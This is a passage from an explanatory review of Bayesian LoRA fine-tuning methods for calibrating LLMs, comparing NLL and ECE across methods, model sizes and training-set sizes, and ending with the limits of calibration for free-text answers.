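Running a large model ten times for each answer is slow. Xiang, Li and Lu (2026) avoid this in *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters* by treating only the last layer as uncertain. Their method runs the model once and then samples last-layer weights, so it predicts about ten times faster than BLoB. It trains a variational last layer together with adapters whose directions must stay perpendicular to each other. Ordinary LoRA corrections tend to shrink to almost a single direction, which could give different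 inputs similar features, and the perpendicular constraint counteracts this. After training, the method replaces the learned covariance with a Laplace approximation.

On Llama 3.1, the method's average NLL on six familiar datasets was 0.44, compared with 0.45 for TFB, 0.46 for BLoB, 0.57 for Laplace-LoRA and 1.09 for the point estimate. On four shifted datasets, its NLL was 0.83, and Laplace-LoRA's was nearly the same at 0.84. The final Laplace step lowered ECE on all six familiar datasets, for example from 8.8% to 3.8% on Winogrande-medium. This may be because the variational training bound had left the variances too small.

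The two comparisons give opposite results for Laplace-LoRA. On OpenBookQA with the same base model, Shi and colleagues measured an NLL of 0.94, worse than their point estimate's 0.61, while Xiang and colleagues measured 0.39, better than their point estimate's 0.49. The method's results evidently depend a lot on details of the set-up. Neither comparison includes a fitted temperature.

### A fitted temperature on newer models

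Samplawski and colleagues did include one when they tested these methods on five sizes of Qwen3. The Bayesian methods all made predictions by sampling weights, except Laplace-LoRA, which sampled logits. The table gives ECE in per cent on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions.

| Model size, weights | Point estimate | Fitted temperature | BLoB | TFB | Laplace-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
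| 0.6 billion | 36.3 | 8.4 | 4.5 | 22.4 | 5.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 20.0 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 14.5 | 18.3 |
| 4 billion | 10.0 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 7.1 | 31.9 |
| 8 billion | 7.9 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 42.9 |
| 14 billion | 5.7 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 45.7 |

The temperature had the lowest ECE at every model size except the smallest. On OpenBookQA, its NLL was within 0.005 of BLoB's for the four larger models.

Laplace-LoRA made the larger models severely underconfident. The largest model was right 90.1% of the time, so if it was underconfident in every confidence bin, its mean confidence was about 44%. A likely cause is that larger models fit the 1,119 training questions with near-certainty, which leaves the variance close to its prior value. Samplawski and colleagues did not test this explanation.

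On Winogrande, the same method did well. The next table gives NLL for the four-billion-weight model with different amounts of training data.

| Training questions | Point estimate | Fitted temperature | BLoB | TFB | Laplace-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 3.433 | 0.679 | 0.718 | 1.785 | 0.653 |
| 640 | 2.789 | 0.647 | 0.591 | 1.630 | 0.615 |
| 2,558 | 1.243 | 0.608 | 0.482 | 0.695 | 0.515 |
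| 10,234 | 0.465 | 0.475 | 0.442 | 0.471 | 0.430 |

All the methods help less as the training set grows, because the point estimate improves. TFB left much of the overconfidence in place on the small sets. The reason may be its tolerance of 0.3% of the training NLL, which allows very little noise when that NLL is already close to zero. Shi and colleagues note that overfitted adapters can usually take a larger tolerance.

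Laplace-LoRA beat temperature scaling at every training-set size, but the comparison may understate how well temperature scaling can work. With 10,234 training questions, fitting a temperature slightly worsened NLL. That should rarely happen when the temperature is fitted on about 30,000 validation questions that resemble the test questions. The validation questions came from Winogrande's largest training set, so they may have differed from the test questions.

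Samplawski and colleagues conclude that someone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier should probably collect validation data and fit a temperature. Weight uncertainty was more useful for choosing which questions to label next. When the model chose its own training questions on a task of matching equations to plots, all the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA reached a lower NLL than the point estimates.

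### Beyond multiple choice

The models in these comparisons had at most 14 billion weights, and on some tasks fine-tuning barely improved their accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, it raised the accuracy of the eight-billion-weight Qwen3 from 91.2% to only 91.8%. A method that does well on that task is mostly recalibrating the model's confidence in answers it could already give before fine-tuning.

Calibrating the probabilities of the options A, B, C and D does not solve the problems of measuring confidence in free text, which has no fixed set of classes. A model can give the same correct answer in many wordings, which divide the probability among them. If a model gives each token in a 200-token answer a probability of 0.98, the whole answer has a probability of about 2%, even if everything in it is true. A long answer can also be partly right, so one would first have to decide what the confidence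 refers to.

These experiments also do not show that a model is right nine times in ten when it writes that it is 90% sure. Such a statement is generated text, and none of the experiments compared these statements with accuracy. According to Shi and colleagues, the reliability of confidence expressed in words is controversial.
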